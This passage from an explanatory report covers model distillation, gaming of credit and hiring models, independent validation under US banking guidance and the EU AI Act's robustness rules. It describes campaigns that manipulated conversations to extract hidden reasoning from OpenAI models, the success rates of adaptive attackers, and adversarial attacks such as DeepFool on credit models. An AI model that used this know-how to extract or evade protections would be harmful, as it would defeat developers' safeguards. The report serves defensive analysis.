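Moonshot has denied that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers said evidence of distillation was lacking, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

The traffic counts are probably the most reliable part of these accusations, because a company can count the queries it receives. Identifying who sent them is harder. Measuring how much the answers improved the rival models is harder still, because a count of exchanges doesn't show what anyone did with the answers. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported.

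At least one detail in the advisory can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. This is a reason not to treat the advisory's account of which model trained which as established, though it doesn't refute the main allegation.

### OpenAI's reports on hidden reasoning

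Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI shows users a summary of this reasoning but hides the full text, which is valuable for training a surrogate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes how operators tried to get the hidden text by manipulating their conversations with the models, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

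The extraction campaign began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted one extraction pattern, an average of about four each, which is too few for a limit on volume to catch. OpenAI searched for related prompts and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It had shut the campaign down by 28 July.

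OpenAI says a core group of the users were associated with Moonshot, but it can't tell whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that the requests did not necessarily succeed and that OpenAI did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a test of stronger protections. Automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. The success rate of a second kind of attack, aimed at the reasoning behind the current request, fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens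 AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

If the first pair of rates applied to each of 16,000 requests, successes would fall from about 8,600 to about 30. However, OpenAI designed both the safeguards and the test, and outside attackers may find methods that its own attackers did not. The test also does not cover copiers who train on the visible answers.

It isn't clear how much those copiers lose by not seeing the reasoning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that trained two versions of the same model on programming and security tasks. One version was trained on the original model's exact reasoning and the other only on what a normal user sees. The version trained on the reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it was ahead only when both could use the largest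 amount of computing tested, and it fell behind with less.

Monitoring is still needed despite the new safeguards. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI's weekly enforcement against unauthorised distillation in 2026 has affected thousands to tens of thousands of accounts.

### What carries over to credit and hiring

A lender can use the same methods to connect accounts. Thirty applicants who share one device, or whose payslips have the same typo, deserve a closer look even if each file seems normal. So do 200 applicants who all enter a debt ratio of 18.7%. However, family members share addresses, and people without a computer may apply from the same library.

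Anthropic has much more time to stop a distillation campaign than a lender has to stop someone copying its loan formula. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a distilled model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains. Anthropic can therefore reduce the damage by stopping a campaign halfway. The copy of the loan formula is complete after four answers with probabilities, and banning the account after that does not affect the copy.

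Language model developers also have more to examine than lenders do. A prompt that asks for hidden reasoning reveals something about its author's purpose, while a loan application contains a few numbers that look the same whoever sends them. Résumés are more like prompts, since an employer can search them for hidden text or for wording that recurs across supposedly unrelated candidates.

A rival laboratory may spend heavily to copy a model worth billions of dollars, but an individual credit model is worth much less to a copier. Its most likely attackers are a broker, a fraud ring or a business customer that wants to stop paying for it. The broker and the fraud ring need few queries. The business customer needs many, but it already makes them in normal use, so there is no unusual activity to detect. The vendor then has to rely on its contract with the customer, or on recognising the copy later.

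The agencies' advice that developers subtly alter responses to suspected copiers should not be applied to high-stakes decision models. A lender that followed it would give some honest applicants a wrong decision or false reasons, when the law may entitle them to the true reasons.

### Shifts in what applicants submit

Query monitoring works best against copying. To find gaming, a lender can compare recent applications with older ones. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), which divides an input into bands and adds up

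(a − e) · ln(a/e)

over the bands. Here e is the share of applicants in a band during a reference period and a is the share now. The index is 0 if nothing has changed. Suppose the lender compares this month's debt ratios with last year's:

| Debt ratio | Last year (e) | This month (a) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 30% | 45% | 0.061 |
| 20% to 30% | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| Above 30% | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |

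The total is about 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action, values from 0.1 to 0.25 should be investigated, and higher values indicate a major shift. These limits don't adjust for sample size. With ten bands and only 100 applicants this month, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.09.

The index shows that debt ratios have fallen but not why. Applicants may be hiding debt, the lender may have advertised to more careful people, or borrowers may have paid off their cards with a tax refund.

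PSI can also miss gaming when few people do it. About 1% of job applicants hide text in their résumés. If the same share of loan applicants moved into the lowest band, the index would be below 0.001. The lender would do better to calculate the index separately for each broker. If 10,000 people applied and the 100 who hid debt were all among one broker's 200 clients, the index for those clients could be above 1.

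### Bunching above the approval line

Because people who game a known rule usually do just enough to pass, too many applicants end up just above the line and too few just below it. Suppose the scores on either side follow a smooth curve that predicts about 200 applicants in each narrow band:

| Score | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to −0.1 | 200 | 198 |
| −0.1 to 0 | 200 | 140 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 200 | 265 |
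| 0.1 to 0.2 | 200 | 203 |

A count of 200 typically varies by about 14, so an excess of 65 is hard to explain by chance. About 65 people have probably adjusted something to cross the threshold, but the test doesn't show which of the 265 they are.

Bunching at the cutoff also doesn't show that applicants did anything wrong. If the lender tells refused applicants that a debt ratio of 18.75% would have been enough, some will pay off just enough debt to reach it and reapply. The lender could check their credit files again two months after approval. A borrower who only hid her debt would be back at 30%, while one who paid it off would still be near 18.75%. Some people take on new debt for ordinary reasons, so the second check is better for estimating how much of the bunching is gaming than for accusing anyone.

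A lack of bunching is weak evidence that nobody is gaming the model. Applicants who are unsure where the cutoff is may aim well above it, and those who guess too low will bunch somewhere else. Staff can also cause bunching by changing customers' figures, as the European bank's loan officers did.

### Inputs that stop predicting repayment

If people change an input without changing what it is meant to measure, the input becomes a worse predictor. Suppose the default rate among borrowers with recorded debt ratios below 20% rises from 5% to 9%. If borrowers who hide debt default 15% of the time and the rest still default 5% of the time, 40% of the group would have to be hiding debt to explain the increase, since 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%.

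A recession could also raise defaults from 5% to 9%. To distinguish the two causes, the lender can refit the loan model on recent borrowers and compare how the weights changed for inputs that people can easily manipulate and for those they can't. If the weight on debt shrinks from −0.8 to −0.5 while the weight on enquiries stays at −0.4, gaming is a plausible explanation. If all the weights are stable but defaults have risen everywhere, the economy is the more likely cause.

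An employer can make the same comparison by checking whether candidates the screening model rates highly still do better in interviews. Interview results come within weeks, so employers may notice a change much sooner than lenders.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Suppose a lender counts a loan as bad if the borrower falls 90 days behind within the first year. It won't have full results for January's loans until the following January. If 50 gamed loans get through each month, the lender will have made about 600 by then. Missed first payments provide an earlier warning, but they are more useful against fraudsters who never intended to pay than against borrowers who hid some debt and struggle later.

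A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of those repay, its recorded repayment rate is 95%, whether 50 or 250 of the 400 people it refused would also have repaid. This makes a stricter rule look better than it is. If the lender tightens its rule to keep out people who hide debt, managers see defaults fall but don't see the careful borrowers who no longer qualify.

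The lender can estimate the default rate among refused applicants by approving a few of them at random. If it approved 1% of the 400 each month, it would have 48 such loans after a year. If half of those borrowers defaulted, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate, but the lender would have to make more loans that will probably go bad, which can also hurt the borrowers. Restricting the sample to small loans for people just below the approval cutoff would limit the harm, but the lender would learn nothing about people further below it. Credit bureau records can show how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, but only for those who got one.

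### Random audits

The lender can avoid the wait by auditing the applications themselves. It picks some at random, asks for payslips and several months of bank statements, and compares them with the figures the model received. If 5 of 500 audited applications contain hidden debt, the best estimate of the overall rate is 1%, and the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.3%.

Auditing the 500 most suspicious applications would catch more people than auditing 500 at random, but it wouldn't give an estimate of the overall rate. A lender that audits only self-employed applicants, for example, will find gaming only among them, and a detector trained on the results will direct later audits to the same group. A lender with a fixed budget could put most of its audits where it expects problems and choose the rest at random to find what it has missed.

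Audits also deter gaming. The refused applicant in the loan example gains $550 by hiding her debt to get a loan worth $1,000 to her. Suppose an audit always finds the hidden debt, and she then loses the loan and an additional amount L, for example because the lender bars her from applying again. Gaming stops being worthwhile when the lender audits more than a fraction 550/(1,000 + L) of applications.

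| Additional loss if caught | Share the lender must audit |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| $1,000 | 27.5% |
| $4,500 | 10% |

If audits find only half of the hidden debts, these shares double. Even auditing every applicant would then not be enough if there is no additional loss.

Severe penalties seem best in the table, but they also frighten honest people. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data, and that may try to raise their measured performance without improving the model. The paper derives two limits for penalties. Penalties below the lower limit leave harmful gaming worthwhile, and those above the upper limit also discourage useful cooperation. The evidence comes from theory and simulations in a different setting, but a lender could face the same problem. Someone with irregular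 income might not apply if an honest mistake on the form could lead to a five-year ban.

### After an alarm

The lender should investigate first, because a sudden change may have an innocent cause. A software update can alter how the form records debt, and unusual queries may come from an auditor. Auditors and researchers can avoid some false alarms by registering their test accounts in advance. The lender should preserve the logs, check whether anything changed on its own side, and look for a shared broker, device or bank account.

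An operator can restrict what a suspicious account receives while it investigates. For example, a vendor could stop sending probabilities to a business customer and send only decisions. For an individual, rechecking documents is usually fairer than refusing the person, because an honest person can pass the check.

OpenAI's response gives some idea of how quickly a well-resourced company can act. It disrupted the campaign three days after the July surge ended and almost four weeks after the first low-level activity. According to The Tribune, OpenAI banned or restricted accounts, tightened its sign-up checks and closed one of the routes to its hidden reasoning. Three days would be too slow against the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards, who took all the money in one day. A lender may therefore need an automatic limit on how much it pays out to newly linked accounts before an employee reviews them.

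If gaming is widespread, the lender may have to retrain the model or change its inputs. It should first correct or remove known false records so that the new model doesn't learn from them. Retraining also makes existing copies of the model less accurate, but only to the extent that its decisions change. A broker's copy will still be useful if the new approval line is almost the same as the old one.

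Suspending the model is a last resort, for example when fraudsters are taking money faster than staff can identify them. The lender then needs a replacement, such as manual review or a simpler rule based on figures it has verified itself. It should decide in advance who can order a suspension and estimate how many applications its staff can handle. Otherwise, honest people who need money quickly will wait in a growing queue.

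An applicant who is wrongly flagged needs a way to appeal. The lender should tell her that it has stopped or delayed her application and which information it doubts, without revealing the exact pattern that triggered the flag. An employee who didn't make the original decision should review her evidence by a fixed date. Appeal results also help the lender measure its detector. Frequent successful appeals mean that it is flagging too many honest people, although some wrongly flagged people will give up without appealing. If the lender has reported her to other firms as a suspected fraudster, it must tell them when she is cleared, or one false alarm could keep her from borrowing anywhere.

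## Independent validation of a model's resistance to attack

A lender that has set quotas, checked its inputs and built a detector still doesn't know how well these defences work against a determined attacker. The people who built them are badly placed to find out, because they tend to test for the attacks they had in mind. In independent validation, the testing is done by competent people who didn't build the model and who have the standing to require changes. The practice is most developed in US banking, although supervisors there designed it to find mistakes in models rather than to test them against attack.

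### Effective challenge

For 15 years, US banks worked from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state banks, adopted it in 2017.

Its central principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on incentives, competence and influence. If the manager who built the loan model also sets the validator's bonus, the validator may be skilled enough to notice that applicants can hide debt but has a reason not to mention it. A validator who works for another department has the right incentives, but she has no influence if the lending team can ignore her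 report.

The guidance recommended separating validators from developers, paying validators for thorough and critical work, and giving them explicit authority to challenge the developers. Developers could do some of the testing, as long as an independent party reviewed it and ran further tests. The best evidence that validators had influence was a record of models the bank had changed after validation.

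The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that the people who use a model seldom question results that benefit them. The European bank's loan officers, whose bonuses depended on the loans they made, had no reason to report that they could reverse refusals by retyping a customer's debts.

### What a conventional validation checks

Under the 2011 guidance, a validation had three parts. In one of them, the evaluation of conceptual soundness, the validator judges whether the model's design makes sense, including its choice of inputs and data. A validator of the loan model might ask why the lender measures the debt ratio on a single day, since applicants can easily hide debt for a short time.

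This part also includes sensitivity analysis, in which the validator makes small changes to the inputs and looks for unexpectedly large changes in the output. The loan model passes easily, because changing the debt ratio by one percentage point never moves the probability of repayment by more than 0.02. But a stable model can still be cheap to game. The refused applicant can get approved by spending $450 to hide some of her debt.

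Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Because loans take a long time to go bad, the guidance recommended early-warning measures in the meantime. Ongoing monitoring checks that the inputs remain accurate, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that the model's results are still reasonably close to those of alternatives. It also tracks overrides, cases in which staff overrule the model, since frequent overrides suggest that something is wrong with it. Tracking overrides would have found nothing at the European bank, because officers changed the inputs instead of overruling the model.

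Any of these checks might uncover gaming by accident, but none requires the validator to act as an attacker. Later work built on the guidance can have the same gap. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) combines SR 11-7 with other US rules into a scheme for validating fraud models. The scheme covers accuracy, changes over time, explanations and fairness, but has no test of resistance to attack, even though fraudsters probe such models to find their decision boundaries.

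### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with the much shorter SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but gives banks more freedom in applying them. The 2011 entry on size comes from a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

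| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence and organisational standing |
| Quality of validation | Judged by the critical review, supported by separate reporting lines and suitable pay | Depends on rigour "rather than on organizational structure" |
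| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 26-2 may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, including its guidance on validation. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, which might include neglecting validation in a way that puts the bank itself in danger.

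The exclusion covers generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions with some autonomy. The guidance therefore doesn't apply to a language model that reads loan applications, but it can apply to a logistic regression or an ensemble of trees. SR 26-2 also restricts the term "model" to complex methods, which excludes simple arithmetic. The four-number loan formula probably still counts because its weights come from a statistical analysis, but a bank could argue that it isn't complex enough. The OCC withdrew its separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring models at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

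A bank may do less work on models it judges immaterial based on their purpose and importance to its business. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A small-loan model that wrongly refuses a few thousand people could be immaterial to a large bank, even if those people badly needed the money.

Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 discusses model extraction or deliberate manipulation by applicants. A bank could cover both threats under general headings such as input quality, but neither document prompts it to do so.

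The OCC partly addressed the gap for newer systems on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework to help its examiners assess AI. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that the framework mentions adversarial testing, red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker) and independent challenge. The framework creates no new requirements. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework places real-time credit decisions in the most critical of four tiers, but applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Examiners may therefore have more reason to ask about attacks on a language model that summarises applications than on the formula that decides the loans.

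### The argument over flexibility

Supporters of the change say that the old guidance had become more rigid in practice than intended. Orrick reports such complaints from the industry, especially about small banks, and in 2025 the OCC had to clarify that it did not require community banks to validate every model annually. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that introduced SR 26-2, also emphasises matching the work to each bank's risks. A small bank that licenses a standard credit score could easily spend its whole validation budget repeating the previous year's paperwork.

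Flexibility is also useful because attack methods change and models differ. A list of attacks written in 2011 would have omitted most of the extraction methods that researchers have published since, and a test designed for mortgage models would be of little use for a model that approves card payments in milliseconds.

The main argument against flexibility is that banks can use it to do less. Testing a model for gaming costs money now, while the losses from gaming come later and are hard to distinguish from ordinary defaults. A validator who wants to run such a test can no longer point to a standard that supervisors will uphold. Rigour is also harder for examiners to check than organisational structure. They can quickly find out whether the validator reports to the developer, but they need expertise to judge whether a simulated attack was rigorous.

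Because generative and agentic AI are excluded, banks must rely on their own governance, which they may not have. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a poll in which 88% of finance professionals reported no working governance framework for agentic AI. The respondents were LinkedIn users who chose to answer, so the true figure could be quite different.

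Supervisors are still questioning banks about their use of AI. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and to explain how they controlled vendors. People familiar with the examinations said supervisors were gathering information and not yet setting requirements.

The case for letting a bank choose how to test its models is convincing, but it is much weaker for letting a large lender skip testing, because some of the harm from a badly defended model falls on honest applicants who had no say in whether it was tested.

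### Choosing an attacker and a budget

A finding that a model "resists extraction" is meaningful only if the validator specifies who the attacker is and what resources they have. For each attacker, the validator needs to state how many queries they can make, what each answer contains, which inputs they control, and how much data, time and money they have. The validator should base these assumptions on the access people actually have, including access through several accounts.

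Suppose the lender in the loan example offers online quotes that leave no mark on a credit file, lets customers type in every figure, and allows each customer five quotes a month. It also rents the formula to a smaller lender, which sees exact probabilities. The validator might choose three attackers: an applicant with five queries a month, a broker with 1,000 queries a month through its 200 clients, and the smaller lender, which submits 10,000 applications.

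### Drawing the fidelity curve

The validator then builds surrogates with increasing numbers of queries and records their fidelity at each stage, both overall and for borderline cases. For the loan model, she can work out part of the curve by hand. A copier who sees only decisions would run the same three bisection searches as before, each starting with two incomes $60,000 apart.

Suppose borderline applicants have incomes spread evenly within $10,000 of the true cutoff. If the copier guesses the middle of the remaining gap, the worst results at the points she searched are:

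| Halvings per search | Total queries | Largest error in the cutoff | Lowest fidelity on borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | $7,500 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 15 | $3,750 | 81% |
| 4 | 18 | $1,875 | 91% |
| 5 | 21 | $938 | 95% |
| 10 | 36 | $29 | 99.9% |

The curve shows the lender where a quota would help. A limit of 12 queries would leave the copier with a poor surrogate, while a limit of 30 would be almost useless. The broker can make 1,000 queries a month, so no quota that honest customers could tolerate will stop it. The smaller lender, which sees probabilities, has a perfect copy after four queries.

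### Finding the cheapest realistic change

To test for gaming, the validator takes a sample of refused applicants and looks for the easiest change that would get each of them approved without making them more likely to repay. She should measure how much money and effort each change would take, and rule out changes that the lender's checks would catch.

The refused applicant's cheapest such change is still to hide 11.25 points of her debt ratio. This costs $450, and the loan is worth $1,000 to her, so this is the weakness to report.

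The validator can test a remedy in the same way. Suppose the lender switches to a six-month average of the debt ratio, and hiding 10 points for that long costs $1,000 instead of $400. The refused applicant would now have to spend $1,125, so she gives up. But someone who scores −0.5 needs to hide only 6.25 points, which costs $625 and is still worthwhile. Suppose also that 1,000 refused applicants all have enough debt to hide, and that 500 of them score above −2.0 and 250 score above −0.8. The remedy then cuts the share who could profitably game the model from 50% to 25%.

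Experiments on real loan records come closer to this test than they used to. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. Its attacks could change only what an applicant might plausibly influence, such as income, debt ratio and credit card balances. The table shows the share of borrowers who later defaulted that each model flagged.

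| Model | Unaltered records | Fixed-size change | Smallest change | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
| Neural network | 77.3% | 69.8% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| Transformer | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |

The fixed-size attack moves each figure by the same share of its range, in the direction that makes the borrower look safer. The next attack, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that moves the borrower across the approval line. Both attacks need inside knowledge of the model, while random changes don't. A validator who tried only random changes would conclude that the logistic regression was barely affected, even though DeepFool reduced the share of defaults the model caught by almost 20 percentage points.

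These attacks still only approximate gaming. They limit the size of changes, not how difficult or expensive they would be to make, and many lenders get debt ratios and card balances from a credit bureau rather than from the applicant. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks leave out much of what shapes real fraud, including borrowers' incentives and lenders' checks.

### Attacking the defences

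A defence can pass a test simply because the attacker in the test doesn't know about it. The earlier anti-distillation experiments showed this when copiers who cleaned up the altered answers recovered much of what the defence had taken away. The validator should therefore assume that the attacker knows how each defence works, though not its secret keys, and adapt the attack accordingly. If the lender rounds its probabilities, the validator should space her queries further apart. If it looks for suspicious patterns within an account, she should spread her queries over many accounts.

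Niewzwaag and colleagues show that testing a model with a fixed-size attack can be misleading. They retrained each model on a mixture of normal records and records altered by an attack, a defence known as adversarial training. After training against the fixed-size attack, the neural network caught 84.7% of defaults in records altered by that attack, but only 68.4% in unaltered records. An attack should make bad borrowers harder to spot. The researchers attribute the result to the network having learned to recognise the attack's changes, which always shift figures by the same amount.

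An attacker who knew this would shift the figures by a different amount. Against DeepFool, the retrained network caught 62.9% of defaults, down from 75.1% with no defence, partly because it flagged fewer borrowers overall.

The researchers recommend training on several attacks at once. This raised the share of defaults the transformer caught under DeepFool from 50.5% to 75.6%, but lowered the neural network's share from 75.1% to 70.5%. A lender can't assume that a defence which helped one model will help another, even on the same data.

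### Fixing the pass criteria first

The Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to set thresholds for acceptable errors in advance and to adjust or rebuild models that consistently failed to meet them. Setting criteria in advance matters for attack tests too, because a lender that chooses them after seeing the results will be tempted to put the pass mark just below the model's score.

The validator and lender might agree on these criteria for the loan model:

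| Attacker | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant, 5 queries a month | At most 10% of refused applicants can profitably game the model | Fail: 50%, or 25% with the six-month average |
| Broker, 1,000 queries a month | Surrogate stays below 90% fidelity on borderline cases | Fail after 18 queries |
| Smaller lender, 10,000 queries a month | Lender detects copying before the surrogate reaches 90% | Fail: exact copy after 4 queries |

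No technical fix for the last two failures would leave the service usable, because the formula is too simple to keep secret from anyone with that much access. The lender should assume that brokers know its rule, and it should spend its money on verifying debt. With the smaller lender, it will have to rely on its contract. The first failure is more useful because the lender can try further checks and audits, then measure whether the share falls below 10%.

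The criteria also need a limit on harm to honest applicants, because a lender could otherwise pass every attack test by refusing everybody. The six-month average, for example, makes people who have paid off their debts wait for a loan.

For systems that read text or act on their own, Aldridge and Krawciw propose certification based on how often adversarial inputs get past the controls. Even if 300 randomly chosen attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be about 1%, and the test does not cover attacks that nobody tried. The result also applies only to the version tested. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises in its framework that a single validation may be insufficient for systems that change through updates or new prompts.

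### How much the validator should see

A validator who can only submit queries sees roughly what an outsider sees, so her results are realistic but incomplete. She might need hundreds of thousands of queries to find a rule that refuses one rare combination of inputs, but with full access she could read it in the code within minutes. Full access also lets her run attacks like DeepFool on the model itself, without first building a surrogate. The best test uses queries alone to measure what outsiders can do today, and full access to find out what could happen if they learned more.

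But every additional person with full access, and every copy of the files, is another possible source of a leak. Intruders have already reached sensitive records held by supervisors. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a framework from the securities industry trade association SIFMA, cites incidents discovered at the Treasury in December 2024 and at the OCC in February 2025. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026), the OCC told Congress that its incident involved unauthorised access to highly sensitive information.

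In July 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC responded with a common approach for their examiners, set out in the *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). A bank identifies the material it considers highly sensitive, and examiners discuss with the bank how to review it. They may read it on site, view it on the bank's systems or accept a redacted version. They can still take a copy for their records if they need one and their superiors approve. An agency that suffers a material breach must normally tell the affected banks within 72 hours of identifying them.

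The agencies' examples of highly sensitive material include network diagrams and detailed penetration test results. They do not include credit models, but the list is open-ended. SIFMA wants firms to keep certain material under their own control, including AI models, their data sources and their validation records.

A lender can adapt these arrangements for the outside validators it hires:

| Arrangement | What the validator can do | What could still leak | Main drawback |
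|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Read code and records on the lender's premises | Whatever she remembers or writes down | Slow, and she may not have her own tools |
| Secure environment | Run attacks on the full model remotely, without downloading it | Results she takes out, or anything a stolen login can reach | The lender can watch and influence the test |
| Contractual limits | Work with a copy on her own systems | The whole model, if someone breaks in | Penalties apply only after the damage |

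A secure environment is usually the best choice for a complicated model, because the validator needs to run thousands of attacks. The lender should check what the validator takes out of it, since a large enough file of inputs and probabilities would let someone rebuild the model elsewhere. The validator should keep her final test cases secret until the end, so the lender can't adjust the model to pass them. She should also send some applications to both the test copy and the live service to confirm that they are the same model.

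None of these technical measures protects the loan formula, because anyone who sees it can memorise its four numbers. The lender therefore has to choose a validator it trusts and forbid her by contract from working for brokers or competitors.

The test report also needs protection, since it lists the easiest ways to beat the model. SIFMA argues that firms should not share penetration test or red-team results externally. That would prevent leaks, but it would also stop a supervisor from checking whether the validation was any good. Letting examiners use the bank's systems to read the full report, and keep only a summary, would address most of SIFMA's concern about leaks. SIFMA also suggests screenshots and oral briefings for some material, which can explain a result but don't give enough detail to reproduce it.

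### Models that belong to a vendor

A lender that rents its model may never see the code or the training data. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to ask vendors for evidence of how they had developed and tested the product, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models when they couldn't inspect the model itself. They also needed a plan in case they lost the vendor. SR 26-2 is shorter but keeps the principle that a bank should understand a vendor's model, validate it through its own staff or outsiders, and monitor how well it works.

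Attack tests make the lender's relationship with the vendor more awkward, because the lender has to copy the vendor's model to draw a fidelity curve. The vendor wants to prevent such copying and may forbid it in the contract. The lender should get written permission, agree on a number of queries and destroy the copy afterwards. A vendor that refuses could run the test itself, but the developer would then be assessing its own model.

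A shared model also has a larger attack surface than any one customer can see. If 50 lenders rent the same credit score, a broker can learn its weaknesses through one lender and exploit them at the other 49. Each lender's test would count only the queries its own applicants can make, so only the vendor can set a realistic query budget for the whole service.

The vendor could admit an independent tester to its own secure environment and give the report to all its customers. This costs less than 50 separate tests and avoids creating 50 surrogates. However, the vendor pays the tester, who may be lenient in the hope of more work. Customers could reduce this problem by choosing the tester together and agreeing in advance on the types of attacker to test against and the pass criteria. Each lender would still have to test its own approval cutoff, checks and explanations, because a sound score doesn't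 protect a lender that accepts the debts applicants report without verifying them.

The vendor may also change the model after the test. Aldridge and Krawciw warn that a vendor's upgrade to a trading system can alter a firm's results without setting off any of its alarms. A lender can check for such changes by sending the model the same few hundred test applications every week and comparing the scores. It should also ask for notice of changes and the right to audit, two of the terms National Law Review recommends banks look for in vendor contracts. If the vendor refuses both, the lender can limit the model to small loans or find another supplier, since under the OCC's framework a bank generally remains accountable for the risks of using a system that someone else built.

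## Laws, supervisory guidance and standards

A lender can skip testing its model for gaming, and a vendor can refuse to let customers test, unless a law, a supervisor or a contract gives them a reason not to. The European Union's AI Act is the most direct law. American and Singaporean authorities have so far relied mainly on guidance. A firm that finds a competitor using a copy of its model must rely on contract or trade secret law.

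### Who has to comply with Article 15

The AI Act imposes most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, check entitlement to public benefits or filter job applications. *Article 15* of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

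The EU AI Act's high-risk list leaves out car and home insurance and decisions about firms, and its entry on credit exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A bank therefore has no duty under Article 15 to protect its fraud filter, although fraudsters have more reason to probe that filter than most other models.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) explains that Articles 9 to 15 apply mainly to the provider. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or uses it under its own name. A lender that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. A lender that rents one is usually only a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the provider's instructions, keeping logs and making sure the inputs it controls are relevant.

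This division works better against extraction than against gaming. The vendor of the loan formula can make copying harder because it decides whether customers see exact probabilities. But the smaller lender that rents the formula decides whether to verify an applicant's debts, and Article 15 does not directly require it to.

Responsibility is also awkward when a provider builds on someone else's model. Punzi and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a list of questions for developers of recruitment software that relies on a third party's language model. These developers must show that the whole system complies, but they may not know how the language model works or when its owner changes it. One question on the list is how they will keep such changes from producing inconsistent results.

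The provider normally gathers the evidence itself. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation by Jugel from the European AI Office, notes that the provider is responsible for declaring that its system conforms to the Act. For credit, insurance and hiring systems, the Act allows the provider to do so without an outside assessor. The provider must write technical documentation, which authorities can demand to see, but the Act doesn't require an independent party to test the model by attacking it before it goes on sale.

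Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to most firms, so the percentage sets their maximum once turnover passes €500 million.

### The attacks that Article 15 names

Article 15(5) requires systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" through vulnerabilities. It then lists the attacks that providers must address "where appropriate":

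- **Data poisoning**, in which an attacker manipulates the training data.
- **Model poisoning**, in which an attacker manipulates ready-made components that the developer uses in training.
- **Adversarial examples or model evasion**, meaning inputs designed to make the model err.
- **Confidentiality attacks**, which the Act doesn't define.
- **Model flaws**, which are weaknesses and not attacks.

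For each of these, the provider's measures should cover prevention, detection, response, resolution and control.

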